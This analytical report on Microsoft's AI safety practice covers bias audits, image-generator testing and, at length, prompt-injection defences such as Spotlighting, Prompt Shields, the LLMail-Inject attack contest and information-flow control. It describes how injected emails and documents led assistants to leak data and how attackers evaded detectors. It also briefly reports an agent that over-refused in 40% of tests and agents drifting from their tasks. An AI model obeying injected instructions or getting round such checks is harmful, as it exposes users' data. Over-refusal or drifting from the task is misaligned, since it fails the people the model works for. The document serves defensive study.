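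Anyone with an account could check whether Microsoft had retired the features by submitting a photograph and seeing whether the service returned an emotion. The effect on people is much harder to assess. Microsoft did not say in its announcements how many customers had used the retired features, how many applications for face recognition it refused, or whether customers who lost access went to another supplier. If most of them did, the decision reduced Microsoft's contribution to the harm more than it reduced the total harm.

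To address the accuracy of face recognition, Microsoft mostly offered tools to approved customers. They could use Fairlearn, a free software package, and a dashboard to compare the error rates of Microsoft's verification software across groups in their own data. Another tool warned them when a photograph was too dark or blurred. Microsoft had found that poor images caused some errors that first looked like unfairness, though it acknowledged that poor images may be more common for some groups. Testing on customers' own data makes sense because lighting and cameras differ from one place to another. But customers have little reason to publish what they find, and Microsoft gave no error rates of its own in the announcement.

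### Speech recognition after the 2020 study

With speech recognition, an outside study came first and the rule followed. The usual measure is the word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "please call the clinic before noon tomorrow" and the software writes "please call a clinic before tomorrow", it has replaced "the" with "a" and dropped "noon", which makes two errors in seven words, or about 29%.

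In March 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, a test of services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates for both groups, 27% and 15%, but the ratio between them was about the same as the average across the five companies.

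The researchers also compared recordings of Black and white speakers saying identical short phrases. The gap was just as large, which suggests that the software struggled mainly with pronunciation and rhythm, and less with vocabulary or grammar. A company with this problem therefore needs more recordings of Black speakers, and extra written text would do little to help.

Microsoft accepted the criticism and concluded that its testing before release "had not accounted satisfactorily" for the diversity of speech among people from different backgrounds and regions. It hired a sociolinguist, an expert on how language varies between communities, and set out to collect more varied recordings. It then had to consider how to gather speech from communities respectfully, and came to think that it should have involved experts earlier. Microsoft later built this approach into the Standard's fairness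 goals, which now apply to many other products.

Microsoft says it "sought to" expand its data and narrow the gap, but it does not report the error rates afterwards. There seems to be no public before-and-after comparison for its transcription service like the one the second audit provided for faces, so the gap may have closed, narrowed a little or stayed the same.

Newer tests provide only indirect evidence about Microsoft's speech recognition. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama (a Native American people) and 23% for speakers they call ChicanX.

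These 2022 tests used only four speakers per group, who read single words inside a fixed phrase. Because the task was so different, the smaller average gap does not show that the industry improved after 2020. The gap also varied by company. Google's service had error rates of 26% for African American speakers and 16% for white speakers, while IBM's had 21% for both. The comparison did not include Microsoft's service, perhaps because the team that built the collection of recordings had used that service to draft the transcripts, which linguists then corrected by hand.

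More recent papers still describe the problem as unsolved. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews several studies that found higher error rates for speakers of minority dialects, including one in which women who spoke those dialects fared worst. Microsoft has helped launch PazaBench, a public ranking of speech recognition systems that initially covers 39 African languages. It could help speakers of those languages, but it doesn't show how well speech recognition works for Black speakers of American English.

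One outside test did include a Microsoft voice product, though for a different task. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* measured how often software picked the right speaker from a recording, using Microsoft's speaker identification service from March 2021 and several open-source models. Average accuracy was 78% for white speakers, 70% for Latino speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. Microsoft's service could handle only 24 speakers at a time, so its part of the test was small. Microsoft restricted access to this and other services in 2022, but did not cite these results as a reason.

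Filings to investors are also an unreliable source on problems like this. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and giving a customer a poor transcript may cost the company very little.

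### The complaint about Copilot Designer

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft software engineering manager outside the product team, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He found that the product, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, would produce sexualised images of women in violent scenes, as well as images of teenagers with assault rifles and of under-age drinking and drug use. Some of these images came from prompts that had not asked for such content.

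Jones reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. In March 2024, he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, CNBC reported. He wanted the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and raise the age rating of its Android app, which was listed as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for investigating and fixing such problems. It did not withdraw the product, but within days CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had used, while some others still produced violent images. Blocking particular phrases is quick, but users can often get around it by rewording the request.

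Jones's examples showed that the safeguards could fail, in some cases easily, but he had no way to estimate how often this happened to ordinary users. Microsoft was much better placed to estimate this because it could count prompts, blocked images and user reports. It responded by describing its processes but gave no failure rate. As with the audits of face analysis, publicity came shortly before a change to the product. Raji and Buolamwini had gone back to measure how much the face analysis products had improved, but nobody did the same here with a fixed set of prompts.

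### How Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

Microsoft has since built its own image models, launching MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. It describes their safety testing in more detail than that of most of its products. The team named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, then went through the following stages.

| Stage | What the team did | Result as Microsoft reports it |
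|---|---|---|
| Training data, both models | Filtered out material such as explicit violence and images of child sexual abuse | The models were "less likely" to learn realistic versions of it |
| MAI-Image-1 without filters | Tried harmful prompts and jailbreaks on the bare model | A "limited set" of harmful or unsuitable images |
| MAI-Image-1 with filters | Switched on classifiers that screen prompts and finished images | "Strong baseline performance", with some edge cases left |
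| Internal attack prompts | Tested again with the filters on, then added detectors for the gaps | A "small subset" needed a closer look, and most of it was mild or ambiguous |
| Public benchmark | Tested the improved filters on outside prompts | The filters blocked more images; the remaining cases were "highly ambiguous" |
| Child safety | Made the filter more sensitive | More blocking, including some false positives |
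| MAI-Image-2 | Reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand | "Only a very small number" were potentially harmful |

The team sensibly tested the bare model first, which showed what the filters had to stop. If it then used the same prompts with the filters on, it could calculate how many harmful images the filters had prevented. In response to the tests, the team also added detectors where it found gaps and tightened the child-safety filter.

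That last change began with prompts that imply children without mentioning them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". Filters of this kind typically score each item and block those above a set threshold. With a lower threshold, a parent who wants a birthday card with children on it may get a refusal. It matters whether the filter blocks 1% of innocent requests or 30%.

The only safety figure Microsoft reports from these tests is the number of MAI-Image-2 images that people reviewed, which measures the amount of review rather than its results. Microsoft describes every result in words, even where the team must have had a number to call a subset small. An overall failure rate would let customers compare the two models and would reveal very little to attackers, though Microsoft may be withholding results to avoid showing which prompts work.

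Even if the reviewers had found nothing harmful in 2,000 images drawn at random from normal use, the true rate of harmful images could still be about 0.15%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful images is (1 − p)^2000, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 0.15%. For a hypothetical service producing a million images a day, a rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 harmful images daily.

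The reviewers found a few potentially harmful images, although Microsoft's example, a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, is mild. The images came from private benchmarking, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the prompts resembled ordinary requests or deliberate attacks. The review is decent evidence that MAI-Image-2 rarely produces shocking images when nobody is trying to elicit them. It doesn't rule out rare failures, and even those matter a great deal in child safety.

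Microsoft's only absolute claim is that the system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. This is reassuring, but its strength depends on how often and how inventively the testers tried to obtain such content, and the company reports neither. Based on these findings, Microsoft rated MAI-Image-2 as low risk and kept the safeguards it had built for the first model.

Microsoft adds more controls when it puts the model into a product. Before offering MAI-Image-2 to developers on its Foundry platform, it ran further tests and set stricter filters for images of children. In Bing Image Creator, its consumer service, system messages steer the model towards caution when a request looks risky, and automated "image judges" check the finished pictures. Microsoft has also built a platform that generates safety tests automatically, because people cannot try every harmful prompt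 by hand. Its researchers have warned that common red-teaming metrics, and tests in which one AI system grades another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

After release, teams monitor flagged prompts and images and adjust the filters. The monitoring records could show how often users receive a harmful image. Neither Jones's examples nor the 2,000 reviewed images can show this, and Microsoft has not published the rate for either model.

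## Prompt-injection defences in Microsoft's Copilot and Foundry

Microsoft's image filters screen for content that is harmful no matter who asked for it. Prompt injections are harder to filter because the same sentence can be innocent or hostile. "Please forward this to the finance team" is an ordinary request when a manager sends it to a colleague, but an attack when a stranger writes it for an AI assistant to obey.

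A language model can't reliably distinguish between the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email. An application keeps these as separate messages but joins them into a single string before the model reads them, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Markers in the string show where each message starts, and training can teach a model to give some messages more weight than others. But the model still processes the whole string in the same way, by predicting what text comes next, so an instruction in an email can affect it much as the user's own request does.

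David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older weakness, databases ran commands that outsiders had slipped into their input. Developers solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and advises developers to plan for an attacker gaining control of every tool the model can use.

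Indirect prompt injection matters much more once an assistant reads email and files. Anyone can send an email, and the assistant has the user's access to private documents and may be able to send messages. An outsider who cannot log in to a company's systems may therefore be able to act through the assistant. Indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft. A serious flaw of this kind came to light in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, and Microsoft fixed it.

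### Lowering the odds or guaranteeing a limit

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine several defences. Some defences are probabilistic and make a successful attack less likely, while others are deterministic and rule out a particular result whatever the model does. For example, an assistant can't leak a payroll file it has no access to.

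| Defence | What it examines or controls | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened system prompt | The developer's instructions to the model | Lowers the odds |
| Spotlighting | Outside text, before the model reads it | Lowers the odds |
| Prompt Shields | The wording of prompts and documents | Lowers the odds |
| TaskTracker | The model's internal activity as it reads | Lowers the odds |
| Task Adherence | The actions an agent plans to take | Lowers the odds |
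| Limited permissions | The files and tools within reach | Guarantees a limit |
| Blocked leak routes | Known ways for data to get out | Guarantees a limit, on those routes only |
| User approval | Selected actions, just before they happen | Guarantees a pause, but not a good decision |
| Information-flow control | Where data came from and who may read it | Guarantees a limit, if the labels are right |

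### System prompts and Spotlighting

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The developer can harden it by adding a warning not to obey anything in the documents that the model reads. This is easy, but the warning is only more text in the same string as the documents. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a warning made almost no difference on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. It helped an older model more, though many attacks still succeeded.

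The same Microsoft researchers proposed Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. They described three methods:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so that the marking runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

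In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model to take no instructions from the marked text.

The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations on one simple attack. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without protection, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

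The paper's headline result is a fall in the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved this on both tasks, but it also made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks, and the researchers advised against using encoding with such models. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Datamarking did no measurable harm to ordinary tasks, so its attack success rates of 3% and 8% are the more realistic figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

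These 2024 results are for models that are now long out of date, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to get around the defence. Google later tested its own version, which inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model, and it would probably be less effective in some languages. If Microsoft's version works the same way, Spotlighting does less to help a model recognise where text came from than its inventors hoped, and the protection may weaken when attackers change their phrasing.

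Microsoft still cited the 2024 result when it introduced Spotlighting in Foundry as a public preview. Customers have to switch it on. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the base64 encoding makes documents longer, which raises the cost and can push large files over the model's input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding to users who don't know about it.

### Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and the LLMail-Inject contest

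Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which Foundry can scan text: the user's input, an agent's request to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. Prompt Shields looks for injected instructions in the input and in tool responses. A customer can set it to block flagged text or only annotate it. In annotation mode the text still reaches the model, so the application has to act on the warning.

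Because Prompt Shields classifies wording, it can miss an attack that doesn't resemble its training examples or flag a harmless document that contains instructions. Published test results for filters like this vary widely. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, the filters of three cloud providers each blocked between 95% and 97% of attacks generated by an automated tool. *Azure Prompt Shields*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, cites an independent 2025 evaluation that found large gaps in commercial filters, including Microsoft's, when attackers adapted to them.

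The most detailed public evidence on adaptive attackers comes from LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, which ran on Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. To win a level, an email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. Entrants knew which defences were in use, received feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing.

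Microsoft reported over 370,000 prompts from the contest in 2025, but its 2026 report refers to over 200,000. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gives counts that explain the difference. The first phase drew 370,724 submissions and the second drew 90,916, for a total of 461,640, of which only 208,095 were distinct prompts. The larger figure therefore counts submissions in the first phase, while the smaller one counts distinct prompts across both phases.

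Besides Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, the contest used an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to flag injections, and TaskTracker, a Microsoft research tool. TaskTracker examines a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, rather than the wording of the text. It compares the activations before and after the model reads outside text, and a simple classifier decides whether the change looks like a switch to a different task. The operator must be able to read the activations, which rules out many commercial models unless the operator runs a second model for the purpose.

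Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded at every step, but that rate counts every failed experiment by people who were still learning. The share of teams that eventually won a level is more informative. In a scenario where the email also had to make GPT-4o-mini reveal a confidential figure, 60% of the teams that attacked Prompt Shields eventually won, compared with 53% for Spotlighting, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences together.

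After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase and 3,688 second-phase attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool.

| Detector | First-phase attacks detected | Second-phase attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
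| TaskTracker reading Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Even the updated version of Prompt Shields missed about a third of the attacks from the first phase and half of those from the second. The researchers point out that real emails are full of instructions, and many of the contest attacks read like normal office mail. A classifier that looks only at the text therefore has little basis for telling them apart. The researchers suggest that future detectors consider whom an instruction addresses and whether the proposed action fits what the user asked for.

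The figures for Prompt Shields are limited evidence of how well it works, because the researchers set a very strict threshold for the classifier and many entrants wrote their emails specifically to evade it. A looser threshold would have caught more attacks. Microsoft says it has since improved Prompt Shields, but its 2026 report describes the improvement without giving a detection rate.

Even a detector that misses some attacks seems to make them less effective, apparently because disguising an attack well enough to pass makes it less likely to work on the model. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that a detector caught had got the assistant to use its email tool, compared with 4% of those it missed. Better detectors also took more attempts to beat. Successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to beat Prompt Shields and 506 to beat the judge, but the judge costs much more to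 run.

Combining the defences helped most. Together, the detectors caught 99.8% of the first-phase attacks, and nobody in the second phase beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. But Microsoft had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the system prompt and several other things between the phases, so it is unclear which changes improved the results. The contest also covered only one kind of harm, sending an unauthorised email.

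Companies also cannot assume that newer models have made the filters unnecessary. When the researchers replayed contest attacks on GPT-5 in its high-reasoning mode, 23% succeeded. At most 0.2% had succeeded against GPT-5 on other benchmarks for agents, which mostly repeat a small number of attack templates. The attack success rates that other developers publish for their own models depend just as heavily on the choice of attacks.

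### False alarms and the choice of threshold

The contest produced better data on missed attacks than on false alarms. At the strict threshold, the detectors flagged none of the harmless synthetic emails, but the researchers had calibrated them on a set of only about 300. A filter with an actual false positive rate of nearly 1% could process 300 harmless emails without flagging any, and even 1% is a high rate when attacks are rare.

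Take 1,000,000 documents with 100 attacks among them, as in the earlier email example, but with a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.5%. If the filter again catches 95% of the attacks, the result is:

- True alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the filter's alarms are false, even though it classifies about 99% of documents correctly. For half the alarms to be real without the filter missing more attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless document in 10,000.

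The operator can trade false positives against missed attacks by moving the filter's threshold. The table below compares the threshold in the example with a looser and a stricter one, using invented detection and false positive rates.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 49,995 | 1 | 0.2% |
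| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9,999 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 100 | 40 | 37.5% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one stops 35 more attacks and adds roughly 280 false alarms for each additional attack stopped. Moving on to the loose threshold stops four more and adds about 10,000 false alarms for each, which makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

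The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If a security analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the middle threshold creates about 840 hours of work, nearly all of it wasted. If the application silently removes the flagged document, users will sometimes get an incomplete summary. If it only stops the assistant from sending messages until the user has looked at the document, a false alarm does little harm and the loose threshold may be reasonable. The harm from a missed attack also varies, and the strict threshold may be good enough where other controls stop the assistant from leaking anything.

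Operators can also raise the share of alarms that are real by scanning fewer harmless documents. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from the scan if there are too many false positives, but the scan will then miss any attack placed in those sources.

False positive rates also depend on the kind of text being filtered. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how several filters handled harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other filters flagged none. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false positive rate for a layered defence, mostly on legitimate text that reads like instructions, such as technical manuals. An IT department would probably see more false alarms than a sales team using the same filter.

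The operator of a filter in use may be unable to find out how often it is wrong, because privacy rules often forbid staff from reading customers' documents to check which alarms were real. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, studies this problem using three open-weight filters, whose models anyone can download. Across 13 public datasets of harmful content, injections and harmless text, the filters missed an average of 46% to 59% of what they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless items.

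A second model, GPT-5.4, then read each item along with the filter's decision and judged whether the decision was right. For the weakest filter, which was right only 58% of the time, about 84% of these judgments were correct. Because some privacy rules forbid a second model from reading the text, the researchers also tried giving a simpler model only a scrambled fingerprint of each item. Most of the benefit disappeared, leaving a gain of at most three percentage points over trusting the filter. The method could help operators estimate error rates in some products, but its accuracy varied a lot between datasets, and the study did not test Prompt Shields.

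### Checking planned actions

Task Adherence checks an agent's planned actions. Microsoft introduced it to deal with "task drift", in which an agent strays from its instructions, whether or not an attacker is involved. The service receives the conversation, a description of the available tools and the agent's planned tool calls. It returns a true-or-false flag and, when it detects a problem, a short reason. The developer then decides whether to block the action or refer it to a person.

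In one example from Microsoft's *Task Adherence* documentation, a customer asks how much mobile data they have used, and the service flags a mismatch if the agent plans to change their data plan. In another, a user asks the agent to write an email to a client, and the service flags the agent's plan to send it because the user asked only for a draft.

This approach can catch an injection that looked harmless as text but leads to an odd action. It is less likely to help when the harmful action resembles the one the user wanted, such as sending a requested email to the wrong recipient. Vague requests such as "deal with my inbox" give it little to compare the plan with. Microsoft has tested the service only in English, although it can work in other languages. The service rejects inputs of more than 100,000 characters, a limit that a long exchange with several attachments could exceed. The documentation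 gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

### Permissions, blocked routes and user approval

Permissions limit what a successful injection can reach. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with the user's access rights, and an organisation can restrict Copilot further by labelling sensitive files and stopping it from summarising files with certain labels. Microsoft also advises giving agents as few privileges as possible and withdrawing each privilege after use. David C mentions a stricter rule that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the company would let the stranger do.

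How well the limit works depends on the organisation's settings. Many employees can open far more files than they need, so Copilot can open them too. Permissions also don't help much when an attacker targets something the assistant legitimately needs, such as the user's inbox.

Microsoft also limits the damage by blocking routes through which data can leave. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route, then looked for variants and blocked others, including certain untrusted links. These blocks work even when the injection has fully succeeded in manipulating the model. But they cover only the routes someone has identified, and each new tool may add another.

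Where neither approach is sufficient, Microsoft asks the user for approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for instance, but the user has to approve the text and send it. This guarantees that nothing goes out without a click, but not that the user reads the draft first. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests out of habit. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds that constant approvals remove much of the reason for having an agent. Approval probably works best for a few serious actions, with a clear explanation of what is unusual about each.

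### Information-flow control

Microsoft's researchers have adapted information-flow control, a long-established idea in computer security, for AI agents. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software (not a language model) checks the labels against a policy and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

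For example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply that draws on both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. This example involves no attacker, and the check would work just as well against a mistake by the model.

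The obvious difficulty is that one untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted, and the agent can then do very little. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that gets around part of this by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. If a user asks the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name.
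2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the text and answers one question: is there a meeting request, yes or no?
3. The main model sees this answer and decides whether to continue.
4. The second model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. The main model tells the calendar tool to create an event from that variable, without reading its contents.

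The system limits what an attacker can make the agent do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's work is accurate. A malicious email could still produce a false "yes" or an event with the wrong details. It could not make the agent forward a document, because the main model never reads the email and a one-word answer leaves almost no room for instructions.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings, using GPT-4o as the model. There were 152 successful attacks on a basic agent without protection. The best probabilistic defence in the comparison, which removes tools that a task doesn't need, reduced this to 20. With the policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that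 none had broken the policies.

The protection came at a considerable cost in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average completion rate falls from 84% without protection to 42% for the basic agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. The researchers call the drop modest, which seems to understate it. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. In other cases GPT-4o used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so current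 models would probably lose less.

The result of zero successful attacks also depended on correct labels. The researchers treated a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. But the guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker phrases an email, so the fixed templates that make a benchmark like AgentDojo a poor test of a filter matter much less here.

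Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature that is off by default. GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support for information-flow control, but it doesn't yet cover every tool. In Agent Framework, one untrusted document normally makes the rest of the run untrusted. A developer can have the software ask the user whenever an action breaks a policy, but this brings back the problem of users approving requests out of habit. The first release also treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so forgetting to label an email connector could remove the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

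## Copilot Cowork and the tools that turn written rules into tests

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that does office work for its user. For example, a user might ask it to research a topic, write a report and email it to colleagues. Cowork uses Anthropic's Claude models to plan the steps and carry them out in Outlook, Teams, the calendar and stored files.

Microsoft put Cowork through Sensitive Use review because it is an agent. More than 30% of the about 450 Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar autonomy in office work. For Cowork, the reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified three main risks: jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, harmful content, and poor accuracy or robustness. Accuracy matters even without an attack, since Cowork could send the right file to the wrong person.

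### Cowork's approval step and its exception

Cowork's main safeguard is an approval step. Before it sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or changes a file, it shows the user a preview to approve or cancel, with a risk level for the riskier actions. Users can pick "Don't ask again" to turn off the prompts for one type of action until the conversation ends. Microsoft writes in its *Application card* for Cowork that this system "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent".

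Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes a looser rule, under which an action that sends or modifies content needs approval only "if the user did not already give permission in the initial instructions". If a user types "summarise this contract and email it to the client", Cowork may be able to send the email without showing the draft. This is convenient, but the user agreed to the email before its text existed, and an instruction hidden in the contract could change what it contains. The card doesn't mention this exception or explain who approves an email when a scheduled task runs with nobody at the computer. In May 2026, before Cowork's general release, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the outside security firm PromptArmor, described file theft through automatically approved emails and Teams messages.

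Other limits don't depend on the user's attention. Like Microsoft 365 Copilot, Cowork has only the user's permissions, and it cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint or read encrypted ones. Microsoft also released Cowork in stages, first to customers in its early-access Frontier programme in late March 2026 and then generally in June. The company says this let the team find real-world problems and check the safeguards before more people used the product, but it doesn't report which problems it found or what result it required before the wider release.

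The report also gives no figures for the tests before release, which it sums up as "a higher degree of resistance". In the application card, Microsoft lists nine risk evaluations, including direct and indirect jailbreaks. One evaluation tested whether someone could manipulate Cowork into emailing unintended recipients or acting without approval. The card describes what good and bad results would look like, but it does not give the results.

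### What the four tools produce

Microsoft offers four tools that could help a team produce such figures or enforce limits like Cowork's, but its account of Cowork doesn't mention any of them.

| Tool | What a team puts in | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| ASSERT | A written policy | Categories of behaviour, test cases, and scores with reasons |
| Agent Control Specification (ACS) | Rules, and the points at which to apply them | A verdict on each checked step while the agent runs |
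| RAMPART | Attack scenarios, red-team findings and past incidents | Tests that pass or fail each time the code changes |
| Entra Agent ID | An agent, a responsible person and the access it needs | An identity with its own permissions |

ASSERT uses a language model to expand a policy into definitions, patterns and edge cases, and then into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours that people can edit. It generates test conversations from the list, runs them against the agent and records the agent's replies and tool calls. A language-model judge labels each run and cites the behaviour and the action that led to the label. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes a travel-planning agent that refused unnecessarily in 40% of cases and broke policy in 60%. A single average score would not show both kinds of failure.

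ACS works while the agent is running. Microsoft defines eight points for checks: when the agent starts and stops, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and each use of a tool. At each point, a policy can allow the step, issue a warning, deny the step or escalate it to a person. The application must then enforce that decision. ACS doesn't keep a record of earlier steps, so the application must also supply any facts the policy needs, such as whether the user has approved an email.

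Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a trial of ASSERT and ACS together on a demonstration agent for a bank. The rule was that nobody could read or change sensitive customers' records without verified authorisation. The agent had a sound check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called it. ASSERT's test conversations exposed the gap. On 72 prompts, the original agent broke the rule 8% of the time, and a version with a stricter system prompt broke it 6% of the time. A single ACS rule covering every type of record reduced the rate to zero.

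The bank agent's other weakness was in handling customers who claimed an authority they had not proved. No data field separated these requests from honest ones, so the developers used a classifier. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a tougher system prompt each eliminated the observed violations. But with the tougher prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of the behaviour it was supposed to permit, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent. Microsoft says the cases are synthetic and don't show how often such failures happen in real use. Still, the comparison is more informative than anything Microsoft has published about Cowork, because it gives a baseline and counts both violations and mishandled permitted behaviour.

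RAMPART comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, and the company used it internally before releasing it in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. An engineer writes a past attack or incident as a test, which then runs whenever someone changes the agent, so an old flaw is less likely to return unnoticed. The most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection. A model can respond differently each time, so a team can repeat a test and set a minimum share of safe runs, such as the "at least 80 percent of runs" in Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026).

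Entra Agent ID gives an agent something like an employee's account. Microsoft requires every agent to have a human sponsor, and it bundles permissions into packages that someone must approve and that expire after a set time. If the sponsor leaves, the service can transfer the sponsorship automatically. It can also block an agent whose behaviour looks risky. These controls help an organisation work out which agent did something and who is responsible for it, but a properly identified agent can still send an email it shouldn't.

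### One rule, from policy to pass rate

This example is illustrative, and its company, cases and figures are invented. A company gives its email agent the rule "never email anyone outside the company without approval". ASSERT might turn the rule into categories like these, which a person would then edit:

- Forbidden: emailing an outsider with no approval; accepting an approval that appears in an email or document; changing the recipient or attachment after the user has approved.
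- Permitted: emailing colleagues without asking; drafting an email to an outsider; sending that email once the user has approved it.

The permitted behaviours are there to catch an agent that refuses too much. The team picks three test cases:

1. Agenda: the user asks the agent to send an agenda to a colleague. It should send the email without asking.
2. Late delivery: the user asks it to tell a client that a delivery will be late. It should show the draft and wait.
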